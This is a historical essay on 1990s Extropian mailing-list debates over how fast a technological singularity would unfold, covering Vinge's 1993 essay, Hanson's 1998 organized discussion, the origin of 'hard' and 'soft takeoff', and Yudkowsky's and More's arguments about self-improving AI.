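# Early Extropian disputes over how fast a singularity would unfold

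## The Extropians, Vinge's essay and the meanings of "singularity"

In the 1990s the members of an email list called Extropians argued about what would happen once machines, or altered human beings, became more intelligent than any person alive. Most of them thought this would happen, but they disagreed about how quickly the world would change afterward. Some expected superhuman intelligence to remake the world within days or weeks. Others expected years or decades of economic growth that would be very fast by past standards but would still involve firms, markets and delays. AI forecasters still disagree about this today, mostly under the names hard and soft takeoff, and several of the people who kept the argument going, including Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, first argued about it on that list.

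The list belonged to a small movement of technological optimists that had gathered around *Extropy*, a magazine the philosopher Max More helped start in 1988. The name was coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Extropians hoped to live indefinitely and to raise their own intelligence, perhaps by becoming uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. They had high hopes for nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects atom by atom, quickly and cheaply, and many of them strongly favored free markets. They were one wing of transhumanism, which The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, describes as a fractious and quasi-utopian movement.

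Extropians argued on a mailing list, where they tended to answer one another line by line. In November 1996 Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer of seventeen, proposed a pamphlet telling outsiders that history might end in 2025. The programmer Hal Finney (1996) answered the outline item by item in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*. He found the big picture plausible but doubted the dates. He wrote that AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s and that uploading needed breakthroughs in a very large number of areas. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) is the fullest record of such arguments. Hanson assembled it from thirteen written comments on Vernor Vinge's singularity essay, Vinge's reply and two weeks of open discussion on the list.

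### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The British statistician I. J. Good published the core of the idea in 1965, before the list existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

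This argument doesn't specify a rate. A machine's ability to design a better one doesn't determine how long the design takes, or whether each gain is as large as the last. If every round took twenty years, the process would hardly feel like an explosion to the people living through it.

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, did say how fast the singularity would unfold. Finney credited him with inventing the term in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), but Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed piece on the Singularity to a column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The word had appeared earlier, in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have had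 ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and expected only a glut of technical riches without it.

The Extropians argued over a talk that Vinge gave at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, lists four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up". Large networks, together with their users, might do the same. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge felt able to name dates. He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing. Two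 years later he gave a looser date, telling Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that the singularity would come within fifty years if his ideas were true.

Vinge argued for speed by analogy. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. Humans can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between itself and us. Vinge then asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the awakening, and answered that we would be in the Post-Human era.

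That phrase became the emblem of the fast view, but Vinge did not calculate it. He introduced his answer by admitting that he had only analogies to point to, and the analogy he gave suggests a direction but does not specify a speed. The same essay contains a much slower-sounding forecast, that developments people had placed a million years away would likely happen in the next century. Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, the performance curves would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up.

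The later arguments rely on Vinge's distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of a dog's life without arriving at any human insight.

In his 1997 book *The Spike*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick renamed the singularity "the Spike", after the shape of the exponential curve made by plotting technology against time. The name suggests something abrupt, and in a passage in *Excerpts from The Spike* he asks what a conscious machine would build five months after it first exists. But in his comment for the 1998 discussion, Broderick put the Spike around 2050, or maybe as early as 2020, and warned readers not to expect it within a few years or even a decade. He wrote that the curve steepens only later. He was right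 to be relaxed about the shape, because an exponential curve has no corner, and the place where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph.

### Three questions in one word

Broderick took Vinge to mean a barrier to confident forecasts of technology. That is a different matter from what happens in a month or two, but people could shift from one to the other because they used the word "singularity" for both. When superhuman intelligence arrives, how fast the world changes afterwards, and whether anyone living beforehand can foresee the result are largely independent questions. A person could expect superhuman machines in 2200, a complete transformation within a week of their arrival, and an outcome that a good economist could sketch today.

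Finney reported in 1996 that some list members used "singularity" to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, and others to mean a kind of event horizon, past which earlier people could not comprehend things. In July 1998 Bryan Moss listed the versions he had heard, which ranged from population curves that go to infinity to a mind emerging from the Internet. Dan Clemmensen (1998) replied in *Re: The Singularity* that the population figures did point to a "relatively sudden" break in old trends. By "sudden" he meant within twenty years or so, while others on the list meant within hours.

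Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, sorted the uses of "singularity" into three versions, which Broderick repeated in his comment. In the Transcension, people become something more than human and unknowable, through augmentation or uploading. The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress, which follows a long S-shaped curve, stops speeding up and starts to slow. The Wall is the date after which people of today can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. The Inflexion Point had some standing among Extropians, though it looks unlike the other two. Sandberg wrote in *The Singularity*, an undated web page, that the Extropians' own list of frequently asked questions used the word for the time when technology develops fastest, which implies slower development afterwards.

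Bostrom, a philosopher, divided the concept differently in his own comment, into three claims: verticality, that technological development becomes extremely fast at some point; superintelligence, that someone creates an intellect greater than human; and unpredictability, that nobody can know what lies beyond. Vinge appeared to hold all three. If the world did speed up and superintelligence did arrive, but people had foreseen the outcome quite well, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom called the choice purely verbal but still wanted an answer, so that people would stop talking past one another.

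In practice, too, one claim could hold without another. Bostrom imagined nanotechnology without superintelligence. Progress would be very fast by 1990s standards, but designing complicated machines would still be hugely difficult, and several years would pass before most things were made with nanotechnology. He also imagined superintelligence without nanotechnology. Nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but important features of the world might still change radically in a very short time. Vinge replied that he regarded Verticality as only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. This concession made the debate clearer, because it treated Verticality as a claim that needs its own argument rather than as part of a definition.

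Writers never finished sorting out the meanings of "singularity". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature. He found three main groupings among them (accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence) and credited Bostrom with noting them in 1998.

Of the three questions, the one about foresight drew the most criticism in 1998, as Vinge himself remarked. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, had already pointed out that a singularity defined as the end of prediction is relative to the observer. If he found a way to make one meaningful prediction, it would not occur for him, however wild events became. Finney argued similarly that people from a few thousand years ago would find most of our present activities incomprehensible, so by that standard we are in the middle of a singularity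 now. Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison between humans facing posthumans and goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and can therefore learn a good deal about minds more capable than their own. Vinge kept his intuition, but over five or ten years he had come to find the level-headed view more plausible. He still found it very credible that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and *less* knowable, though this claim does not imply whether the change would take a weekend or centuries.

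Hanson therefore treated timing as a separate question. On the second day of the open discussion, he posted *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) and asked exactly what Vinge was claiming. He took Vinge to mean that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved.

### Four curves

Doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double, is a convenient measure of speed. We can compare four different paths for a quantity that equals 1 today, perhaps the stock of useful knowledge.

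| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve with a ceiling of 16 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 14 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 15 | 3.7 | 16 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | infinite | 3.8 | 16 |
| 32 | 16 | – | 9.3 | 16 |
| 48 | 64 | – | 13.9 | 16 |

The exponential doubles every eight years. It becomes enormous, but its value on any date is finite. On the hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: eight years, then four, two, one, six months and so on. These intervals never add up to more than sixteen years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 16. The S-curve stays close to the exponential at first, climbs fastest around year 28, when it passes half its ceiling, and then flattens out. The step stays flat for sixteen years and then makes its entire rise at once.

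Sandberg gives the general rule for a quantity X that grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is 1 and slower than exponential if φ is less than 1. X reaches infinity at a finite date only if φ is greater than 1.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, works out a neat family of cases. He writes the exponent as (n+1)/n and starts from x = 1:

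dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n

The solution becomes infinite at t = n. This happens at t = 1 when the exponent is 2 (n = 1), and at t = 10 when the exponent is only 1.1 (n = 10). Any exponent above 1 produces infinity in finite time, because each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion (about 7% when the exponent is 1.1), and a series whose terms shrink by a fixed proportion has a finite sum.

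This makes the curves hard to tell apart early on. With n = 100, the quantity is about 169 at t = 5, compared with 148 for a pure exponential. Errors in historical data could easily hide a gap of that size, even though only the first curve reaches infinity in finite time.

Sandberg found few if any serious defenders of the idea that something real would become infinite, though he added that an equation with an infinity in it may describe growth well for a while before other factors intervene. Vinge rejected the infinite reading in his 1998 reply. He had borrowed "singularity" by way of general relativity to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. Vinge (2005) repeated in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that a singularity is not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite.

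Peter McCluskey, another commenter in 1998, granted that the idea of a singularity jolts ordinary people out of expecting the future to be a straight line and gets them to expect an S-curve. But he complained that the term's mathematical flavour pushes people with an apocalyptic bent further, from S-curves to square waves (the step in the table). He proposed renaming it "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge agreed that the hint of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness, and he liked "the transcendence".

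An S-curve whose steep part lasts six weeks will look like a step on a graph marked in years. The dispute over McCluskey's two shapes is therefore about elapsed time, which the participants were already describing with another pair of terms.

### Hard and soft takeoff

In a hard takeoff, intelligence goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within hours to months, while a soft takeoff takes years or decades. In his 2005 talk, Vinge said a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs. He said that in a soft takeoff, people might still be debating when it began and ended.

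It is unclear who coined the terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff". The earliest known uses date from 1998, and they already seem to repeat earlier ones. Hanson wrote his comment before the open discussion began on September 6, and it quotes "soft take-off" as Vinge's own phrase for a transition lasting "about a century", which Vinge did not expect. Vinge must therefore have used the phrase earlier. In his reply to the commenters, Vinge used both terms, explaining a soft takeoff as a slow transition but not defining a hard one. He imagined two states racing to build a military superintellect and called a hard takeoff during such a race a possible extinction event. He wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and hoped for one, but he expected the transition to be superfast.

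On September 16, Vinge (1998) set out three scenarios for planning in *Singularity: Vinge responds*: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff if AI was the route, while amplified human intelligence might develop slowly and then turn explosive. He then bet on which outcomes were most likely, though he called doing so foolish. He ranked first a very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, in which great numbers of small processors work together. He ranked second no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Amplified human intelligence tied for third with a gentle scenario he called Metaman, after Gregory Stock's book about a global superorganism.

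Others used their own terms. The day after Vinge's post, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, distinguished a "Strong" from a "Soft" Singularity, and said he could not think offhand of a major technologist in the field who had heard of the Strong one and preferred the Soft. *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), from the same month, describes intelligence enhancement as having a "relatively long takeoff time", where "takeoff time" simply means how long the process takes.

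"Hard" has kept roughly its old meaning since then, but "soft" now refers to shorter transitions. Hanson quoted a century for a soft transition, whereas Vinge's 2005 talk gave "years" and *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the later debate took place, gives years or decades. A ten-year transition counts as soft under both later definitions, though it is ten times faster than the one Vinge had been calling soft before September 1998.

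## How the argument ran on the list, 1996 to 2000

List members argued about the pace of change for nearly two years before the earliest surviving talk of hard and soft takeoffs. When Finney answered Yudkowsky's pamphlet outline in November 1996, he pointed out that the steady doubling of computer power already depended on ever-faster computers, so the feedback loop Yudkowsky expected was already running and had so far produced ordinary exponential growth. Finney also argued that if everyone thought and lived ten times as fast, progress might run ten times faster by the calendar, but the people taking part would notice no acceleration. He doubted that nanotechnology would arrive soon, because it depends on a machine called an assembler, which is very hard to build without already having one.

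In July 1998 a different dispute began, over whether anyone could forecast past a singularity. Hanson, an economist then on a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley, asked whether his forecasts about 2098 were really no better than those an ancestor might have made in 1898. Eugene Leitl, in an answer that Clemmensen quoted, said they were essentially no better, because if 2098 fell after the singularity, one could safely rule out only what breaks the laws of physics. Clemmensen thought a modern forecaster could do slightly better. A forecaster of 1898, such as Mark Twain, would have imagined only human futures, whereas a modern one knows to spread the odds more widely. But Clemmensen saw no way to choose among the physically possible futures beyond that, since a superintelligence might turn out to be a Mark Twain fan and make Twain's vision come true.

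Hanson replied that insight builds up gradually. He argued that people in 1998 knew more about 2098 than people in 1898 had, and would probably know more again in ten years. The best experts on banking already knew things that bear on banking after a singularity, even though nobody had written a book on it. He saw no point at which knowledge of the future suddenly drops to nothing. Leitl answered that it was dangerous to think one could make useful forecasts across "decades of dramatic growth", because people would wrongly suppose they could plan for it. Even Leitl, who was as pessimistic about foresight as anyone on the list, described growth that lasted for decades.

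### Thirteen comments and a reply

By then Hanson had been collecting essays for a more orderly debate. On August 17, Hanson (1998) told the list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's singularity writings, and that thirteen had done so. Vinge would reply, and then anyone could join in. The invitees, whom Hanson listed in full with the comments, included I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. None of them contributed. The fast side was counting on Drexler's machines to rebuild the world quickly, but it had to argue without him. Without Varian and De Long, Hanson was the only economist among the commenters.

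The thirteen who did write included three science fiction authors (Broderick, Gregory Benford and David Brin), the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen, and the list regulars Alexander Chislenko, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. The others were More, McCluskey, Sandberg, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Bostrom gave no date in his comment, but in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

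The table gives the position each person took in the comments, the reply or the open discussion. "Little said" marks the four who barely addressed speed.

| Participant | How fast | Expected date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | "Superfast"; a very hard takeoff most likely | 2005–2030 | Superhuman minds could run simulations far faster than brains can |
| Yudkowsky | An hour to a year after the first transhuman AI; the last stage perhaps under a second | 2005–2030 as a guess, 2005 as a target | A program that improves itself gets better at improving itself |
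| Bostrom | Radical change in a very short time is possible | By about 2033 | Superintelligence and nanotechnology would each soon lead to the other |
| Broderick | Gradual at first, with a runaway later | About 2050, perhaps 2020 | Technology follows a steepening curve |
| Finney | Research could speed up enormously while society lags behind | Computers outweigh brains in a few decades | Total computing power keeps multiplying |
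| Hanson | Spurts of growth, in line with past acceleration | New kinds of mind within a century | Easy improvements run out, and a one-time gain in speed gives a one-time gain in output |
| More | A Surge; big gains in intelligence could take years, decades or centuries | None | Superintelligences must work with slower people, firms and materials |
| Sandberg | Acceleration for at least a few decades | None | Complex growth changes its character over time |
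| Chislenko | Periods of ever faster growth, no single break | None | Better hardware still needs better design methods |
| McCluskey | An S-curve | None | "Singularity" tempts people to imagine a sudden step |
| Sullivan | Exponential rather than explosive | None | People at the leading edge adapt as their tools improve |
| Benford | Little said | None | Some resistance always interrupts a runaway, and most people won't take part |
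| Brin | Little said | None | Without a rapid gain in wisdom, spreading weapons will ruin civilization |
| Nielsen | Little said | Next few decades, as an assumption | Physics and computer science set limits that people can discover |
| Porter | Little said | None | Proposed sorting all the scenarios by their assumptions |

Only Vinge and Yudkowsky thought the singularity would most likely unfold in months or less, and they also agreed on the likely dates. Most of the others described the shape of a curve without saying how long any part of it would last. Chislenko, for example, supposed that programmers could already model the mind of a small insect, and that computers forty years later would have a million times the memory and speed. "All we'll get is a lot of very fast insects," he wrote. This is a good objection to relying on hardware alone, but it doesn't address how long better design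 methods would take to develop.

### Could anyone understand posthumans?

Much of the exchange concerned the question that Hanson, Clemmensen and Leitl had argued over in July. Vinge had invited this. His essay described an opaque wall across the future, and his reply to the commenters reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither claim specified a rate of progress. The audience also mattered, because few Extropians shared the doubt Vinge had mostly met in earlier conversations, that anyone could build a human-level mind. They aimed their objections at what would come afterward.

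Hanson and Bostrom also had practical reasons for objecting to the claim that the future beyond the singularity was unknowable. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and that Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Bostrom pointed out that if people could foresee nothing beyond the singularity, including the effects of their present actions, they would have no reason to try to make it go well.

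Hanson mainly argued that humans, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly. He added that even very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail. He also argued that groups already manage systems too complex for any one member to grasp, so humanity's understanding isn't limited to what one person can hold in mind.

Bostrom argued from motives instead. He reasoned that people would build the first superintelligences, or become them, so the new minds would have their builders' values unless the builders made a serious mistake. With very advanced technology, those minds could make the world fit their values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, work out which state of the world would best satisfy each one, and predict that history will settle into one of those states. Bostrom called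 this the track hypothesis. He thought a superintelligence devoted to turning the universe into park benches was possible, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He also admitted that knowing the winning value might not tell us much, since it could be very hard to compute, for example, what arrangement of matter maximizes pleasure, or what living in it would be like. The argument depends on the builders getting the values right, and Bostrom did not estimate how likely that was.

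Others had declared the question hopeless because posthumans would stand to us as we stand to insects. Finney used the same analogy to argue that some prediction might be possible. An insect may understand nothing, but its instincts amount to a working model of the world. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct, and lice and roaches have long thrived alongside people. At the coarse level of detail an insect's model covers, it predicts humans reasonably well, and humans might manage the same with posthumans. This offers limited comfort, though, because a butterfly that can dodge a hand still has no warning that someone is about to plough up the meadow.

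Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only some points that gave him an intuition the other way. He even sketched a superhuman that people could imagine fairly easily. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human mind, while a vast unconscious organization did most of the mental work, so it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He kept the strong claim of unknowability only as a hunch. He said that he, like the fans, enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

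Vinge still saw the coming change as a break. On September 19, the last day of the discussion, he compared it to the growth of an embryo into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but that would understate the change. The comparison again concerned how different the result would be, and the growth it describes is gradual, taking about nine months.

### From understanding to timing

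The two weeks of open discussion began on September 6. Hanson had announced in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (Hanson, 1998) that Vinge expected to be "slow and/or brief" because of his teaching. On the second day, Hanson wrote as editor in *Singularity discussion has begun* (Hanson, 1998) that conversations about the singularity rarely went deep enough on any one topic to make progress. He asked people to pick a few central issues, state their claims clearly and offer evidence.

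Less than two hours later, Hanson followed his own advice and posted as a participant. He wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him about unknowability and that the central issue was now timing. Most thoughtful people, he thought, would accept that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might create superhuman minds and a world we can hardly picture. Vinge suggested that this was likely within a few decades, and that once the minds existed, the transformation would take a few years at most. Hanson wanted an analysis to support such a short timescale but could find only an analogy. When More had challenged Vinge on speed, Vinge had referred him to the reply to Bostrom, which Hanson said only rephrased the 1993 essay's comparison with natural selection.

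Finney and others took up the question, but the conversation soon spread to nanotechnology, uploads, quantum computers and Yudkowsky's self-improving AI. On September 11 Hanson said he would stop responding to Yudkowsky's analysis for the time being, to keep attention on Vinge's. Yudkowsky objected that this made debate impossible. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but "too abstract to be analyzed for correctness or flaws". He argued that somebody had to turn it into a specific model with assumptions others could challenge, or people would be left with "battling analogies" that no one could settle. He listed what a real argument would have to cover, including how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of computer power) could last, how a seed AI would develop, and how human society might disturb both.

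Hanson answered that the idea had been for Vinge to flesh out the claims himself. If Vinge couldn't or wouldn't, Hanson would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. He found Yudkowsky's assumptions too unusual to stand in for whatever Vinge had meant, and he had restricted the topic to Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy and that a sound analysis from anyone should count. To him the singularity was an event that happens to a civilization, and Vinge was "the person who noticed it", so he was asking about Earth's singularity rather than Vinge's concept of it.

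### Vinge's ranking and "O.K. Uncle"

Vinge's longest contribution to the open discussion reached the list on September 16, when Hanson forwarded it. In it, Vinge divided the possibilities into no singularity, hard takeoff and soft takeoff, and added that many different mechanisms could produce each of them. He denied having written off Bostrom's upload scenario. He credited uploads with avoiding most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible, but thought that by themselves they would give only weak superhumanity.

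The same message contained Vinge's bets, dated September 15, in which he ranked a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second. He gave no probabilities, so the gap between the two could be large or tiny.

He had explained the second possibility more fully in his reply to More. There he proposed, half-jokingly, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best a software system can do grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware:

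S = k log₂ H

Here H is the power of the hardware, S is the effectiveness of the software and k is a constant. Each doubling of H adds k to S, so twenty doublings make the hardware about a million times more powerful but add only 20k to the effectiveness of the software. If hardware doubles at regular intervals, software improves at a constant rate. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he hadn't said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

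He did suggest a way to tell which outcome to expect. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept designing large systems as deterministic engineering, but he thought a singularity was likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods to get the performance they wanted. Developers now train the strongest AI systems on data instead of programming their behavior rule by rule, which is much closer to the biological approach. That counts against Murphy's Counterpoint, which he ranked second, but it doesn't help to choose between a hard takeoff and a soft one.

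Hanson responded 33 minutes after he forwarded the message, beginning "O.K. Uncle." He wrote that he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold a discussion together. By "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but these were not part of the concept, and he was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". Hanson compared him to Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had never publicly defended his private opinions about how soon it would come and how fast things would then change.

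Hanson was right on the substance. Vinge had called the transition superfast and put a very hard takeoff first, but his only argument for speed was an analogy with natural selection. Both a week and a decade would be extremely fast compared with evolution, so the analogy gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. The charge of unwillingness is harder to judge. Vinge had warned that he would have little time, and he had never offered the timing as his central claim. But on September 19, three days after Hanson's complaint, he wrote about embryos and horizons and still said nothing about how long the transition would take.

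Yudkowsky's diagnosis explains better than Hanson's why the discussion stalled. Critics cannot test a claim that has no stated mechanism, however willing its author is to discuss it. But if Vinge's idea was too abstract for anyone to check, Yudkowsky had no grounds for calling it correct. He could still fairly say that he found it convincing and had a model of his own to offer.

That model was already online. Yudkowsky had written a web page, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), in response to the other comments. In it he called More's doubt about the step from human-level to superhuman AI the best objection anyone had raised, and conceded several times that More could be right. He thought a seed AI might get stuck at the human level for some years, ten at most. Hanson had wanted this kind of claim from Vinge, with a mechanism and a number, although Yudkowsky's number was a guess. On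 September 18 Hanson dropped his restriction and criticized a different argument of Yudkowsky's, based on Moore's law, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it only as an illustration of positive feedback.

By then the rest of the list had gone off topic again. Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity always stays in the future, because people see further ahead as their intelligence grows. J. Maxwell Legg quoted a member called den Otter, who preferred to define it as the arrival of superintelligence, a real event on a fixed date, perhaps thirty years away. Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible in which each participant sees the singularity through his own profession. In it, Vinge the mathematician sees models breaking down, while Hanson the economist sees a rapid but knowable change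 like earlier revolutions. Porter announced that he had settled the outstanding questions by flipping a coin.

### Opposite ends of a spectrum

The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson outlasted the event. In June 1999 Lee Daniel Crocker, another list member, recalled a panel at Extro3, one of the Extropians' conferences. Nearly everyone there had accepted Carl Feynman's picture of an intelligent being that invents a more intelligent one, and so on. Only Hanson had objected, saying that economies create things and people don't create them in isolation. Yudkowsky replied that he and Hanson were at opposite ends of the list's spectrum, but that the average person would see very little difference between them because both predicted gigantic upheavals.

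He also wrote that the disagreement was really a matter of which analogy you use. In his account, someone who pictures the singularity as a larger version of the technological advance between the years 1000 and 2000 will expect strong feedback and a shorter doubling time, while someone who pictures it as a larger version of the step from Neanderthals to Cro-Magnons will expect something far more extreme and also unknowable. Nine months earlier he had said that battles between analogies could not be resolved.

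The comments reached a wider audience in 2013, when More and Natasha Vita-More included *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* in their anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*. The anthology also contains the 1993 talk that the comments discuss, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The reprinted discussion has only eight contributors: Brin, Broderick, Bostrom, Chislenko, Hanson, More, Nielsen and Sandberg. It includes Hanson's and More's arguments against a sudden transformation but omits Yudkowsky's comment, which made the most detailed case for one.

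## Would smarter minds keep building smarter minds?

More did not accept one step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In his comment on Vinge's essay, he singled out the assumption that superintelligence would follow human-level AI "quickly and almost automatically". He had no doubt that somebody would build a human-level machine, but he didn't see why much smarter ones should follow soon afterward.

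Max More pointed out that the world already has billions of human-level minds, and that the cognitive scientists among them have not raised anyone to a higher level of intelligence. He saw no reason for a machine of equal ability to do better. The machine might think faster than any one person, but a community of researchers gets a similar advantage by dividing the work. A fast thinker would also still have to run experiments and wait for the results. More thought that real progress needed fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, which speed alone would not supply.

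More conceded that once superintelligence existed, building something even smarter should be easier, just as people are better placed to build a superintelligence than any animal was to build a human. He still expected large gains to take years at least, and possibly centuries.

His comparison with cognitive scientists has a weakness. They can't rewrite part of a brain and run the new version the same afternoon, but a program might be able to do that to itself.

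### A program that rewrites itself

In *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) credited More's challenge with prompting him to write a long design document for a seed AI, a program that can rewrite and improve itself. He wrote in his comment on Vinge that "an acorn is not a tree," and a seed AI could likewise start well below human intelligence.

In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (September 7, 1998) described the progress of a seed AI with three quantities. Power is its raw computing capacity, intelligence is what it can do, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent program can write better code for itself, which makes it more efficient. That frees some of its computing power, which it can use to become even more intelligent.

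Whether this loop keeps going depends on the size of each gain. Suppose a first gain of 10 units of intelligence lets the program find a second gain of 5, then one of 2.5, and so on. The process adds 20 units in total and stops. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process continues. Yudkowsky called the point where this begins the Transcend Point. He guessed that a seed AI would reach it when it understood its own architecture, meaning the program's overall design rather than its individual routines. Until then the AI would be stuck at a bottleneck while human programmers tinkered with it, and afterward its intelligence would rise in a sharp "snap".

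He expected the snap to start below human intelligence, pass it rapidly and stop only when the AI was clever enough to develop nanotechnology or some other quick way to build more computers. He argued that the snap was unlikely to stop at human intelligence, because a program with all human abilities would also have a computer's speed and accuracy at routine calculation, which would already put it well beyond human level.

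Yudkowsky then argued that the future would depend on how much computing power the first seed AI needed. If its programmers wrote clumsy code, it might need a hundred times the power of a human brain. Once it had rewritten itself to be as efficient as a brain, it could maintain its old level of intelligence on 1% of that power and use the other 99% for further growth. If the programmers wrote very good code, the AI might match a human on a tenth of a brain's power. It would then have no spare power to gain by rewriting itself, and might stay at human level through two or three more doublings of computer power.

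The second case was his concession to More. Nearly all humans have roughly the same intelligence, and Yudkowsky allowed that this might mark a bottleneck that any kind of mind would run into. He said little to support his ten-year limit on such a stall. He assumed that human engineers would keep doubling computer power every eighteen months, which gives about a hundredfold increase in ten years, so he was in effect betting that this much more power would get any stalled program improving again. He mentioned that intelligence might have absolute limits, or that the next step might need a huge increase in power. He thought both unlikely because he saw no arguments for them, though he had no real arguments against them either.

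### Easy gains come first

The next day Hanson asked what Yudkowsky was basing these conclusions on, if not a comparison with other ways intelligence has grown. Hanson wrote that if being smart means what a six-year-old takes it to mean, knowing a lot and being able to do a lot, then people are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago, so we have plenty of experience of intelligence improving itself. He drew three lessons from that experience. People try the easy improvements with big payoffs first, which cancels out the advantage of being smarter later on. The whole world economy improves together, rather than one creature improving alone. And big, easy improvements are rare, so most growth comes from accumulating small ones.

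Hanson had explained the point about easy improvements in his comment on Vinge, using an engineer who works at making itself 1% smarter. Suppose the first improvement takes a year. If the next one is equally hard, it takes about four days less, because the engineer is now 1% more productive. Each later improvement also takes about 1% less time than the one before. These times add up to only 101 years, after which the engineer is infinitely intelligent. This explosion depends entirely on the assumption that the work never gets harder. If each improvement is 1% harder than the last, the two effects cancel, every improvement takes a year, and intelligence grows by 1% a year forever. If each is 2% harder, growth slows down.

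Hanson gave several cases where further improvement does get harder. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable things first, and the benefit of more schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without shortening the time needed to double computing power, because chips became harder to design as the engineers improved.

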